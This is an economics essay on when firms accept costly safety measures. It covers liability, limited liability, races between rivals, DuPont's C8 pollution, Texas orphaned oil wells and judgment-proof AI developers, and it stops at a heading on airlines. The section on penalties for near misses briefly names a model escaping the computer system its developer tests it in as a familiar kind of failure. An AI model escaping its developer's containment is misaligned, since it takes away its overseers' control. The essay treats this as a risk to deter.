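# Profit, growth and safety: when firms accept costly measures to reduce risk

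## What a firm gains and loses by paying for safety

Airlines, chemical plants, oil wells and AI systems can harm people. The companies behind them can usually make harm less likely by spending money, waiting longer before they sell something, or turning away some business. Since the early 1970s, economists have studied when firms make such sacrifices. One branch, the economics of accident law, studies how far the prospect of compensating victims makes a firm careful. Corporate finance examines how a firm's debts, cash and prospects change the risks its owners want to take. Both usually assume that a profit-seeking firm pays for safety when the losses it expects to avoid exceed the cost.

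A safety cost is the money, delay or lost sales that a firm accepts to lower the chance or size of harm. It is a unilateral safety cost if the firm's rivals do not bear the same cost. A common rule is a safety requirement that binds every competitor at once. Whether rivals bear the same cost matters more for a six-month delay, which hurts a firm mainly when its competitors do not wait, than for a chimney filter, which costs roughly the same whether or not competitors have one.

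Firms have motives other than profit. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three worked at OpenAI, point out that companies consist of people, many of whom care how their products affect others. The paper still mostly assumes that firms seek only profit, as a worst case, because their other motives rarely conflict with safety.

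### Profit, cash, growth and the owners' stake

Whether a company is rich enough to afford safety depends on what "rich" means, and it can mean at least four things. A company may earn a profit, hold a lot of cash, expect to sell far more in five years than it does now, or be worth a great deal to its owners. Companies often have some of these without the others. A start-up can lose money every month and still have billions in the bank from investors, and a profitable manufacturer can run short of cash because it has spent its money on factories that aren't finished.

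A growth-stage firm gets most of its value from sales it expects to win and spends heavily to win them, while a mature firm gets most of its value from the earnings of an established business. Dickinson (2011), in *Cash Flow Patterns as a Proxy for Firm Life Cycle*, classifies firms by the direction of their cash flows. A growth-stage firm takes in cash from customers, spends cash on investment, and still raises money from lenders or shareholders. A mature firm also takes in cash from customers and invests, but it repays debt or returns money to shareholders. Very young firms, which have yet to reach the growth stage, invest and raise money while their operations lose cash.

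Mauboussin and Callahan (2023), in *Trading Stages in the Company Life Cycle*, applied a modified version of this method to American listed companies from 1990 to 2022. Growth firms had a median return on invested capital of 11.2%, slightly above the 10.3% of mature firms. The bigger difference was in sales growth, which was 9.9% a year over the next three years for growth firms and 5.4% for mature firms. A firm's size was a weak guide to its stage. In 2022 Amazon's operations brought in $105.6 billion on Mauboussin and Callahan's adjusted figures, but it counted as a growth-stage firm because it invested $145 billion and took in another $29.3 billion through financing. Firms can also return to an earlier stage, and a quarter of the mature firms were back in the growth stage three years later.

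### The decision rule

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) sets out the simplest account of accidents. A firm spends x on care, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. If an accident does harm h, the best x for society is the one that minimizes x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. A firm that must pay for all the harm it causes faces the same sum, so it chooses the same x even if it cares only about its own costs.

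Several things can stop the whole bill from arriving, and others can add to the price of care. A fuller rule has room for them. A safety measure pays for the firm if

**Δp × min(L + R, W) > λc + Δw × V**

The left side is the loss that the firm expects to avoid:

- Δp is the fall in the probability of an accident.
- L is what the firm would pay for the harm, in compensation, fines and clean-up.
- R is the franchise value it would lose.
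- W is what the firm is worth to its owners.

The right side is what the measure costs it:

- c is the price of the measure.
- λ is the value to the firm of a dollar in hand.
- Δw × V is the market it expects to lose to rivals, where Δw is the fall in its chance of winning that market and V is what the market is worth.

In *Banks with Something to Lose*, Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan (1996) define franchise value, a term from banking, as the present value of the profits that a firm expects to earn as a going concern. R is the part of franchise value that the firm loses if an accident destroys trust in it. This loss can happen without a court order, for example if passengers stop booking.

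The rule includes W because of limited liability, which means shareholders can lose what they put into a company but not their personal assets. Once that investment is gone, a larger accident costs them nothing more. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. λ equals one for a firm that can borrow easily. It rises above one under a financing constraint, when raising money is hard and each dollar spent on safety displaces something worth more than a dollar.

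This year's profit affects the rule only indirectly, by leaving the firm with cash, which lowers λ, and by indicating future profits, which are included in R and W. A highly profitable firm with a close rival may therefore have a weaker reason to pay for safety than a less profitable firm with no competitors.

### The rule in numbers

Suppose a measure costs $10 million and cuts the risk of a serious accident from 2% to 1%. If an accident happened, the firm would pay $600 million for the harm and lose $200 million of franchise value. The measure therefore reduces the firm's expected loss by 1% of $800 million, or $8 million, which is less than it costs, so the firm refuses. If the loss of franchise value were $600 million instead, the expected saving would be $12 million and the firm would accept. The table varies one assumption at a time, starting from this example.

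| Situation | Expected saving | Cost to the firm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = $600m, R = $200m | $8m | $10m | Refuse |
| L = $600m, R = $600m | $12m | $10m | Accept |
| As above, but λ = 1.5 | $12m | $15m | Refuse |
| As above, but λ = 1 and the owners' stake is worth $300m | $3m | $10m | Refuse |
| Large stake, λ = 1, and the measure also delays a launch | $12m | $110m | Refuse |

The firm in the fourth row might have the same business as before but so much debt that only $300 million would be left for its owners. They would lose that $300 million whether an accident cost $300 million or $1.2 billion, so they count only $300 million of the larger accident's cost.

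The figures in the last row are much larger. The delay lowers the firm's chance of winning a $2 billion market by five percentage points, an expected loss of $100 million. The measure would then be worthwhile only if an accident would cost the firm at least $11 billion. Disputes over safety budgets tend to be about c, but for a firm competing for a new market, c may be small compared with the expected loss from delay.

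Now suppose the accident would do $3 billion of harm in total. Cutting its probability by one percentage point is then worth $30 million to society, three times the price of the measure. The firm pays for $600 million of that harm. The other $2.4 billion is an externality, harm to people outside the firm that the firm does not pay for.

An obvious remedy is to make the firm pay for all the harm it causes. With L at $3 billion, R at $600 million and owners who have that much to lose, the measure saves the firm $36 million, so the firm accepts it even when cash is tight. It still refuses the delay, which would lose it $100 million. Most of that is not a loss to society if a rival serves the market and earns the money instead. Society loses only what customers forgo by getting the product later or getting a worse one. Liability can therefore correct the left side of the rule without removing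 the firm's largest reason for refusing.

### Two firms and one measure

An example with two firms illustrates the difficulty. Each firm decides whether to adopt a safety measure, and the figures show firm A's profit first, then firm B's.

| | B adopts | B does not adopt |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts** | 100, 100 | 60, 130 |
| **A does not adopt** | 130, 60 | 90, 90 |

If firm B adopts the safety measure, firm A earns 100 by adopting it too and 130 by not adopting it. If B does not adopt it, A earns 60 by adopting and 90 by not adopting. Either way, A earns 30 more by not adopting, and B is in the same position. So neither adopts and each earns 90, although each would earn 100 if both adopted. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even when both firms want the safer outcome.

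Askell and colleagues use a table of the same form and list five things that make cooperation more likely. Four are changes to the payoffs: a larger reward when both firms adopt, a smaller loss for a firm that adopts alone, a smaller gain for the firm that takes advantage of it, and a worse result when neither adopts. The fifth is trust, meaning how likely each firm thinks the other is to cooperate. With the numbers used here, trust doesn't affect A's choice, because A gains 30 by refusing whatever B does. But suppose the firms expect to meet again, and B's retaliation would cut A's payoff from taking advantage of B from 130 to 95. A would then do better to adopt if B adopts, but still do better to refuse if B refuses, so its choice would depend on trust. A will adopt if it is at least 86% sure that B will.

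A common rule works more directly. It removes the two outcomes in which only one firm is careful, leaving a choice between 100 each and 90 each. Firms can have a selfish reason to ask for such a rule, and Askell and colleagues cite Microsoft's call for regulation of facial recognition as an example of a company doing so. They also ask why drug companies, which gain a great deal from reaching the market early, have not raced to sell untested medicines. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and customers have already raised the minimum level of safety.

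### When customers can see safety

Customers can change the payoffs in the table without government help. Suppose they can tell which firms have adopted the measure and, when only one has, they move business worth 40 to it from the other firm. The firm with the measure then earns 100 instead of 60, and the firm without it earns 90 instead of 130. Each firm now earns 100 with the measure and 90 without it, whatever the other does, so both adopt it. Any shift worth more than 30 would have been enough.

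Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, rely on this force to argue that the case for product liability is weak for a wide range of goods, since firms already have reason to make them safer if injuries may reduce sales. But this incentive requires customers to know how risky each firm's product is. Suppose a water heater has a 1% chance of bursting and doing $5,000 of damage. A $20 valve halves the chance and so saves the buyer $25 on average. Buyers who can see the valve and understand it will pay for it. But if they know only how often heaters burst in general, they will not pay one manufacturer more than another, so no manufacturer fits the valve. Shavell proves more generally that, without liability, firms take the right amount of care if customers can observe each firm's risk, and none if customers know only the average.

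The victim also has to be a customer, because a firm's customers lose nothing when its truck hits a stranger's car.

Many of AI developers' customers care about safety because they are businesses with reputations of their own. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with chatbots. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency suffers for it, so agencies will pay for a safer model or train it further themselves. Competition generally pushes their spending above the level that would maximise the whole industry's profit, since part of what each agency gains is business it takes from the others. But competition also reduces their profits, which under some conditions lowers total investment in safety. The supplier may spend too little in any case, because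 each agency bargains over its own fee and the supplier collects only part of what its safety work is worth to them all.

Tsoy leaves catastrophic risks out of the model. This is a large omission here because a travel agency has good reason to worry about its chatbot's legal advice, but very little reason to pay for protection against, for example, a stranger using the same AI model in a cyberattack on a hospital.

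### How these failures look in AI

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review that governments commissioned and more than 100 experts helped to produce, describes the incentives of AI companies in similar terms. Harm from AI often falls on third parties, such as a person whose face appears in a fake sexual image and who was never a customer of the company whose model made it. Harm may also be diffuse, slow to appear or hard to trace, and then L is small regardless of what the law provides. Existing law does apply to AI companies, but responsibility is spread across model developers, application builders, deployers and users, and it is unclear how well courts can assign it.

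They also describe the right side of the rule, where a company that holds back a model for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor. This applies most strongly to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which are policies on the safeguards their models need at each level of capability. Most such efforts remain voluntary, and Bengio and colleagues find limited evidence on how well voluntary measures hold up over time. The two-firm table suggests one reason for doubt, since a promise that a firm can withdraw does not change the payoffs in any of the four cells.

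The size of Δw for an AI developer is much less certain than talk of a race implies. Askell and colleagues, who worry about racing, concede that being first may bring no advantage. A follower can learn from the leader's research, see what customers want and wait until the rules are clear. If so, restraint costs a developer little and the dilemma mostly disappears. Researchers use formal models of AI races to try to work out when this happens.

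### What growth stage should change

Growth-stage and mature firms differ in several terms of the rule, so theory alone does not determine which will be more careful.

The argument that growth makes firms careless starts with the right side. Growing firms often need more money than they earn, so λ may be high, and their market is large and still open, so delay is expensive. Mature firms have steadier cash and customers who are less likely to leave during a six-month wait. But a growing firm's value lies almost entirely in sales it has not yet made, and one bad accident might end its chance of making them. A company with a single unproven product may not survive a death the way an oil company can survive a spill.

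An example shows how these two effects of a big prize compare. Suppose a firm has a 50% chance of winning a market, a delay would lower that to 45%, an accident would shut the firm out altogether, and there are no other costs. The delay gives up a tenth of the firm's prospects for certain, so it is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of an accident by more than ten percentage points. The value of the market doesn't affect this threshold, because a bigger prize raises the expected losses from waiting and from an accident in the same proportion. A bigger prize therefore does not by itself make a firm reckless or careful. The decision depends on how fast rivals are closing in, how much risk the extra time removes, and whether customers and regulators really would abandon the firm after an accident.

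Limited liability adds another reason for carelessness. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*, imagine an entrepreneur who puts $10,000 into a firm and asks to borrow $100 million. With so little at stake, the entrepreneur would favour projects that pay enormously if they succeed, even if success is unlikely, because lenders bear most of the loss if they fail. Skipping a safety measure can be a similar gamble. In the fourth row of the earlier table, owners with a $300 million stake save a certain $10 million by refusing the measure and add $3 million to their expected losses, an expected gain of $7 million. The expected losses of the firm's creditors and the victims it cannot pay rise by $9 million.

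Lenders can anticipate this and refuse the loan, as Jensen and Meckling expect, charge more for it, or watch the borrower closely. People who live next to a plant have no contract in which to negotiate such protections. The argument applies to firms whose owners have little to lose, whether the firm is a tiny start-up or an old company on the edge of bankruptcy. It hardly applies to a growth-stage firm that investors value at hundreds of billions of dollars, unless its owners think that value will vanish if they fall behind.

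Some evidence from banking supports the opposite effect, that firms with something to lose are more cautious. *Banks with something to lose* reports that American banks with high franchise value held more capital and took less risk with their portfolios between 1986 and 1994. This fits the theory but does not prove that franchise value made the banks cautious. Demsetz and colleagues count efficiency among the sources of franchise value, so good management might make a bank both valuable and prudent.

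If franchise value makes firms careful, competition that reduces it should make them less careful. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, tested whether this explained the troubles of American banks in the 1980s, with more competition making bank charters less valuable and so leading banks to take more risk. A later theoretical paper, *Competition and Risk Taking in Banking*, presents a model in which thin margins bring a bank closer to failure, and the bank may instead respond by choosing safer loans. Even then, the lower margins destabilise the bank more than the safer loans protect it.

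The competing explanations lead to different predictions about the same firm. If cash is the constraint, safety spending should fall when money is short and recover when it returns, even if competition hasn't changed. If firms cut safety for fear of losing markets, a company with more cash than it can use should still cut its testing short when a rival gets close, but should stop doing so once both firms must follow the same rule. If firms are protecting franchise value, the most careful should be those that would lose the most future business after an accident, which could include a young airline as easily as an old one. And if owners take risks because other people would bear the losses, the worst safety records should belong to firms with little left to lose, regardless of age or growth rate.

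## When liability falls short: DuPont's C8 and small oil producers in Texas

Valuable firms have more to lose from being careless, but liability still failed to deter DuPont because any bill was uncertain and decades away. The chemical company had been in business since 1802, employed 10,000 scientists and had a reputation for looking after its workers. Yet between 1951 and 2003 its plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia, released more than 1.7 million pounds of a toxic chemical into the air, the ground and the Ohio River. Liability also failed to deter small oil producers in Texas, because they could escape the bill through bankruptcy. Many owned so little that no court could have made them pay for the leaking wells they left behind.

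### What DuPont's managers knew

DuPont used perfluorooctanoic acid to make Teflon, the coating on non-stick pans. The company called it C8, but it is now better known as PFOA. It does not break down in nature and builds up in human blood. Lawsuits later forced DuPont to hand over thousands of internal documents. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2017) used these documents to reconstruct a decision that DuPont's executives made in May 1984. Shapira and Zingales (2026) published a longer account in a law journal under the same main title.

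By the early 1960s DuPont's chief toxicologist had found that C8 enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. In 1981 DuPont's supplier, 3M, shared a study in which the young of exposed rats had eye defects. DuPont then monitored the babies of seven employees who had worked with C8, and two had eye and nostril defects. The company moved women out of the unit but did not tell regulators or people living near the plant.

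In 1984 DuPont quietly sent employees to collect tap water in the surrounding towns, and several samples contained C8. Executives then met to choose between giving up C8, burning the waste in an incinerator, and carrying on as before. They carried on, and output roughly doubled. The memo's writer expected the medical and legal departments to want C8 eliminated altogether, but dismissed their view on the grounds that those departments had no incentive to take any other.

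The executives may not have known how dangerous C8 was. The same memo recorded a consensus that long-term low exposure was not a health hazard. DuPont learned only in 1988 that C8 caused cancer in animals, and the internal letter describing it as potentially the company's "biggest tort issue" dates from 1992. But the executives chose not to find out more. When DuPont's scientists asked in 1991 for money to study the effects on workers, the minutes recorded the reply: "Do the study after we are sued."

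### The price of an incinerator

DuPont could easily have afforded the incinerator. According to the 1984 memo, it would cost $1 million to build and about $1 million a year to run. Managers thought that giving up C8 would endanger profits of $100 million to $200 million a year, so the running cost was at most about 1% of those profits.

Shapira and Zingales ask whether the incinerator would have been a good investment for the shareholders. They compare its cost with the damages that DuPont eventually paid, and convert both into 1984 values. A payment due in the future costs a firm less than the same payment today, because the firm can invest the money in the meantime. At an interest rate r, a payment of F due in t years has a present value of

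**F / (1 + r)^t**

They set r at 9.8%, the yield on short-term US government debt in 1984. At that rate, $1 million due in 33 years has a present value of about $46,000.

The incinerator's running costs would have risen with inflation, so they discount these costs at 5.6%, after subtracting expected inflation of 4.2%. At that rate, $1 million a year forever is worth about $17.8 million in 1984. The $1 million for construction brings the total to $18.8 million.

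The next step is to discount what DuPont paid. The table applies the 9.8% rate to each payment whose size is public.

| Year | Payment | Amount | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | State fine | $0.2m | $0.06m |
| 2005 | Settlement over drinking water | $107m | $15m |
| 2005 | Health study and medical monitoring | about $350m | $49m |
| 2005 | Federal settlement for failing to report risks | $16.5m | $2m |
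| 2017 | Settlement with about 3,500 people | $670m | $31m |
| | **Total** | **$1,144m** | **$97m** |

Shapira and Zingales round the total to $100 million. If π is the probability that DuPont would have to pay, the incinerator was worth buying only if

**π × $100 million > $18.8 million**

which means that π had to exceed about 19%. Suppose a manager in 1984 had somehow known exactly what DuPont would pay and when, but put the chance of getting caught at 10%. The incinerator would then have saved $10 million in expected damages at a cost of $18.8 million, and a manager who cared only about shareholders would have rejected it.

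The incinerator would have been well worth its cost to society. Shapira and Zingales estimate that C8 did about $350 million of harm, in 1984 money, to the 70,000 people in the six nearest water districts. They attribute about $19 million of the $25 million in annual harm to kidney cancer, assuming 21 extra cases a year, a 27% chance of death in each and a value of $3.3 million per life. They may have overestimated the number of cases, because they apply the doubling of risk found at the highest exposure to everyone in the area. But their estimate leaves out damage to nature, harm to people elsewhere and the suffering of those who fell ill. Even a tenth of the estimated harm would have exceeded the cost of the incinerator.

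This assumes that the incinerator would have worked. In a 2017 trial, DuPont argued that burning C8 might have released another toxic chemical. However, company documents from when DuPont rejected the incinerator list cost as a reason and include plans to prevent such a release.

### How firm is the 19%?

The 19% is a threshold, and Shapira and Zingales do not claim to know what probability the executives had in mind. The threshold also changes a good deal under different assumptions.

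| Assumptions | Cost of incinerator | Damages avoided | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | $18.8m | $100m | 19% |
| Incinerator runs for 28 years | $14.9m | $100m | 15% |
| 28 years, interest rate of 13.5% | $10.9m | $43m | 25% |
| 28 years, incinerator avoids only half the damages | $14.9m | $50m | 30% |
| 28 years, DuPont also pays $10 billion in 2025 | $14.9m | $316m | 5% |

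The second row corrects an inconsistency in the published figure, which includes the cost of running the incinerator for ever, although the rest of the calculation covers only 28 more years of DuPont making Teflon with C8. The third row uses the yield on ten-year government bonds in May 1984, which suits damages that are decades away better than a short-term rate does. A higher rate reduces the present value of the damages more than that of the incinerator's cost, because spending on the incinerator starts at once.

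The fourth row may matter most. By 1984 DuPont had been releasing C8 for 33 years, and an incinerator could not have undone that. Yet the calculation assumes that the incinerator would have avoided everything DuPont later paid. Shapira and Zingales point out that a big clean-up might have alerted the public to the earlier pollution. If so, the incinerator could have raised DuPont's chance of being sued, and the executives had even less reason to buy it.

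The last row is hypothetical and tests a claim in the later paper. Shapira and Zingales argue there that costs imposed after 2017 are unlikely to change their conclusion because they come so late. At a discount rate of 9.8%, $10 billion paid in 2025 is worth only $216 million in 1984. That would still triple the bill, and polluting would then have been profitable only if the chance of getting caught was below 5%. The later paper also equates $1 billion in 2017 with $100 million in 1984, but the right figure at the same rate is $46 million. A roughly tenfold reduction is correct for DuPont's payments as a whole, because it made many of them in 2005.

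Shapira and Zingales list four strokes of luck that helped plaintiffs catch DuPont. A farming family whose cattle had died found, through a family connection, a lawyer named Robert Bilott, who normally defended chemical companies. DuPont's own lawyers wrote candid emails without realising that a court could obtain them. West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people exposed to a toxic substance to claim the cost of medical check-ups, even if they were not yet ill. And Bilott's team used settlement money to pay residents $400 each to give blood and answer questions, which produced a study large enough to link C8 to six diseases. If each event had an independent 50% chance, all four would happen about 6% of the time.

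But this is the probability of discovery by only one route. A journalist or a different lawyer might have found the story, or an employee might have leaked it. An employee of 3M did report concerns to the regulator, which led 3M to announce that it would stop making the chemical, and the announcement helped Bilott to identify C8. If there had been ten independent routes, each with a 6% chance, DuPont would have had about a 46% chance of being caught.

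Better evidence comes from an amnesty in 1991, when the US Environmental Protection Agency let chemical companies report old risks without facing full penalties. They sent in 11,000 reports, about four times as many as in the previous 15 years combined. Companies had evidently been withholding a lot of information, so an executive in 1984 could reasonably have expected not to be caught. We can't tell from the data whether the odds of discovery over the next three decades were 5% or 30%, and the table shows that the difference matters.

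### Why DuPont's reputation did not protect its neighbours

The calculation leaves out the business that DuPont might lose if people stopped trusting it, which would lower the break-even probability. If the executives put the chance of discovery at 5%, a 28-year incinerator would have paid for itself once damages and lost business together reached about $300 million in 1984 money.

The executives probably did not fear such a loss. Most people who bought non-stick pans did not drink the water, and Shapira and Zingales cite studies finding that companies lose little business when they harm outsiders. The executives personally had even less to fear. By the time national newspapers took up the story in 2003, 19 of the 29 people on DuPont's 1984 board had died or retired. Shapira and Zingales searched the press for the executives who had sent or received the key documents, and the only one they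 found in coverage of C8 was the company's chief medical officer.

DuPont could act quickly when the public was watching. In 1988 it volunteered to stop making chlorofluorocarbons, the aerosol gases that scientists suspected of destroying the ozone layer. The ozone layer was world news, but hardly anyone outside the industry had heard of C8. DuPont also set strict limits on its own workers' exposure to C8 years before it did much for the neighbours. Its valuable reputation seems to have made it much more careful about harms that might soon become public than about one it could hide. The same could be true of a growing company with a famous product.

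Larger fines might therefore backfire, because they give a company more reason to hide the evidence. One of DuPont's lawyers ran workshops for employees on what not to write down about C8. Shapira and Zingales prefer to bring the facts out sooner, for example by giving whistleblowers a share of the fine, and to make delay less profitable by charging more interest on damages. The 2017 settlement would have had to be about $14.7 billion to hurt DuPont as much as paying $670 million in 1984.

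### Oil producers who could not pay

An oil well that has run dry still has to be plugged, usually with cement, or it may leak oil, gas and salt water. Plugging it earns the owner nothing. A small company can pay out its profits while the well produces and go bankrupt once it runs dry, leaving the state to plug it. Such a company is judgment-proof, meaning that it owns too little to pay for all the harm it causes.

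It also has little reason to buy insurance. Shavell, whose 1986 paper analysed the problem, returns to the person who has $30,000 and might cause $100,000 of harm. If that person buys full insurance, seven-tenths of the premium pays for the $70,000 of harm that they could never have paid for themselves. The policy mainly benefits the victims, so even someone who dislikes risk may sensibly refuse it or buy a smaller one. A law can change this by requiring firms to have insurance before they can do business.

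Texas passed such a law in 2001. It required oil and gas producers to buy private cover for environmental costs they might not be able to pay, typically through a bond. The company that issues the bond pays the state if the producer doesn't. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, insurers set the price based on whether a producer could cover its environmental costs and whether it had operated safely in the past. A careless producer with no savings therefore had to pay more for its cover, before any damage occurred.

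Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used this law to find out whether bankruptcy had been encouraging pollution. Simply comparing the years before and after 2001 would have been unreliable, since the oil price and much else changed too. But producers in Texas had to renew their licences every year, and Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* explains that the regulator had assigned each of them a month for doing so. Two similar producers could therefore face the new requirement at different times for reasons unrelated to their safety. The data run from 1997 to 2006, long enough to compare the rate at which firms left the industry before and after the change.

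Large producers provide a second comparison. They had enough money to pay for most accidents, so the law should have changed their behaviour very little. If the problem was that bankruptcy shielded firms from these costs, small producers should have reacted most.

That is what happened. The requirement greatly improved small firms' environmental outcomes and reduced their production. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Some oil that was expensive to extract stayed in the ground, and Boomhower thinks extracting it may have cost society more than it was worth.

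The Texas evidence is stronger than the DuPont case on why firms take risks, because it does not depend on guessing what managers believed. Outcomes improved after the law changed who would pay for an accident. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from producers taking more care and how much from careless producers leaving. The difference hardly matters to people living near the wells, but it matters to anyone who wants to copy the policy. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such rules can also drive out firms whose work is worth more than the harm it risks, just because they are poor. Boomhower's finding that production moved to firms with better records suggests that this was not the main effect in Texas.

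The law did not end the problem. The Texas Tribune's *Texas oil companies face new deadlines to plug inactive wells* (2025) counted more than 150,000 inactive wells in the state, nearly 8,900 of which had no owner because the company was bankrupt or had disappeared. Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow* (2026) reported more than 12,000 such wells by April 2026, 37% more than a year earlier. A campaigner quoted there blames the sale of old wells to ever smaller companies. A large producer can sell a well while it still yields a little oil, which passes the duty to plug it to a buyer who may never be able to afford the work.

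The bonds may also be too small. According to the Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift*, their size depends on how many wells a company has, which may not match the cost of plugging them. Suppose a company has 100 wells that would cost $3 million to plug, and a bond of $250,000. If the company walks away, the bond still leaves the state $2.75 million short.

Several states have tightened their rules. Texas will require companies to plug wells that have been inactive for 15 years, with enforcement from September 2027. Utah and New Mexico have gone further. Both now require companies to set aside enough money to plug their wells, according to *States are taking action to stop future orphaned wells* (Peltz, 2026).

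### When a rich parent owns a poor subsidiary

A large company can make itself partly judgment-proof by putting a dangerous plant into a subsidiary (a separate company that it owns) that has few assets. If the subsidiary can't pay for all the harm it causes, the parent usually doesn't have to cover the rest.

The US Supreme Court strengthened this protection in 1998 in *United States v. Bestfoods*, a case about the federal law that makes polluters pay to clean up hazardous waste. Some lower courts had been willing to hold parent companies responsible for their subsidiaries' waste on fairly broad grounds. FindLaw's *Supreme Court Issues Major Decision Limiting Liability of Corporate Parents Under CERCLA* explains that, after the ruling, a parent had to pay only if a court could disregard the legal separation between the companies under ordinary corporate law, or if the parent had itself managed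 the operations that caused the pollution. An awkward side effect of the second condition is that a parent that takes charge of its subsidiary's waste to make it safer may become liable for it.

Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared subsidiaries whose parents gained protection through the ruling with those whose parents did not. Toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% more in the first group. Owners in that group had invested less in equipment and methods that reduce pollution, and their plants do not seem to have been producing more. Sussman (2019), in *Discussion*, a set of slides on an earlier draft, gives the fall in pollution-reducing changes to production as 15% to 17%.

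A 5% to 9% rise is modest, and liability for cleaning up waste is only one of the costs that pollution can bring. But the parent companies could often have paid, and the size of the whole group did not protect the plants' neighbours once the law had separated the group's money from the plants' debts. The Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* describes another study, which found that each additional layer of companies between parent and plant was associated with 39% more toxic emissions. That figure is weaker evidence of causation, because a company with an unusually dirty plant already has more reason to add a layer.

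In 2015, when thousands of people were already suing over C8, DuPont moved the business that had used it into a new company, Chemours, which had much less money. The judge ordered DuPont to clarify who would pay the plaintiffs. DuPont still bore some responsibility and announced the $670 million settlement two years later, but it referred reporters' questions about C8 to Chemours.

### When a trillion dollars is too little

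Whether a company is judgment-proof depends on the size of the harm it causes. A driller with $50,000 cannot pay for a leak that costs $500,000 to clean up, and a company worth $1.5 trillion cannot pay for an accident that does $10 trillion of harm. An AI model that helped someone start a pandemic might do that much damage, though chemical plants and oil wells are unlikely to.

Suppose the $1.5 trillion company could spend $3 billion on a measure that lowers the probability of such an accident by 0.1 percentage points. The measure is worth $10 billion to society but at most $1.5 billion to the company's owners, because they cannot lose more than the whole company. They would refuse it for the same reason the driller refuses to maintain a valve.

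A company in this position has some reason to prevent a disaster but no financial reason to limit its size. If it could cut the harm from an accident from $10 trillion to $5 trillion, for instance by installing a way to shut a model down quickly, society would be $5 trillion better off if the accident happened. The owners would gain nothing, because either amount would wipe them out.

Victims could not collect $1.5 trillion either. A company's market value is mostly what investors expect it to earn in future, and after a catastrophe it might earn nothing. Victims would then have to share the cash, buildings and equipment that remained, even though the owners had lost $1.5 trillion. The gap between what owners lose and what victims can collect is widest for growth-stage firms, because a mature firm of the same value is likely to own more that a court could sell.

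Liability can still deter smaller accidents. A firm worth $1.5 trillion can pay for $20 billion of damage, so it has a good reason to avoid causing it if courts can establish who was responsible. But the precautions that prevent smaller accidents may not prevent disasters. An AI developer might work hard to stop its models giving bad medical advice, for which people can sue, and do too little about rare disasters that would bankrupt it.

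### Insurance and penalties for near misses

Texas reduced the problem by making small firms buy cover before they drilled. A government could try this with frontier AI developers, but the cover would have to be compulsory, for the reason Shavell gives. If the $1.5 trillion company bought full cover against a $10 trillion accident at a fair price, 85% of the premium would go toward compensating other people for damage the company could not pay for itself.

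The insurer would also have to be able to see what precautions a firm was taking. Shavell finds that compulsory insurance tends to make firms more careful when insurers can observe their precautions and adjust the price, but can make them less careful when insurers cannot, because someone else now pays for their accidents. An insurer can inspect a well and look up its owner's record. To judge an AI developer, it would need access to the developer's safety tests and security arrangements before each release, and people who understood them. It would also have to set a price for covering disasters that have never happened.

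Even a well-informed insurer might not be able to pay. If the accident had a 0.1% chance of happening each year, the expected loss would be $10 billion a year, which a very large company could conceivably afford as a premium. But in the year of the accident, the insurer would need trillions of dollars at once. No insurance company has that much, and reinsurers, which insure insurers, cannot supply it either. An insurer that sold the policy anyway would itself be judgment-proof, so it would have the same reason as its customer to ignore the worst outcomes.

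A more realistic law might require insurance for the first $100 billion of harm. The insurer would lose $100 billion in any large accident, so it would have a strong reason to insist on precautions that make one less likely. But it would still have no reason to care whether the accident did $1 trillion of harm or $10 trillion. The government could insure the rest and charge for it, since it will probably pay for some of it anyway. But officials would need to know about as much to set a fair price as to regulate the developer directly.

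Another approach is to charge the company while it can still pay. Near misses and small accidents are much more common than catastrophes, and some have the same causes. Suppose that 100 serious near misses are expected for every $10 trillion catastrophe. The company could pay at most $1.5 trillion of the catastrophe, which leaves $8.5 trillion unpaid. If a court charged it a hundredth of that, $85 billion, for each near miss, its expected payments would equal the expected harm. A company worth $1.5 trillion could survive at least the first few such penalties. It would then have a reason to spend money on preventing near misses, which would also help prevent catastrophes that begin in the same way.

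The size of the penalty depends on the number 100, and nobody knows what the right number is. If it is 1,000, the penalty is ten times too high, and a developer might give up useful work to avoid it. The method also does nothing about a catastrophe that comes without warning. It works best for familiar kinds of failure, such as a model getting out of the computer system where its developer is testing it.

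The DuPont case points to a further problem, which is that companies can conceal near misses. A near miss often has no victim, so the company may be the only one that knows about it, and an $85 billion penalty would give it a strong reason to keep quiet. A law would at least have to require companies to report near misses, punish concealment more heavily than the incident itself and reward employees who come forward. In the United States, a person who exposes fraud against the government can receive 15% of the penalty. Even 1% of $85 billion would be $850 million, which should be enough to persuade an employee to report.

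American courts would find it hard to impose such penalties under existing law. They usually award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, only if a company consciously disregarded the danger. Shapira and Zingales add that judges and juries tend to base the amount on the company's wealth, and often hesitate to impose a penalty far larger than the harm. In the C8 trials, the plaintiffs' only expert witness on the size of the penalty testified about how much money DuPont made per minute.

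The West Virginia ruling on medical check-ups is a small precedent for making a company pay before the worst harm has happened. Most American states do not allow such claims, and the cost of a blood test is far below $85 billion. A legislature that wanted developers to pay for the risk of a catastrophe would probably have to write the rule and the penalty formula itself.

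## US airlines: profits, new carriers and accident rates

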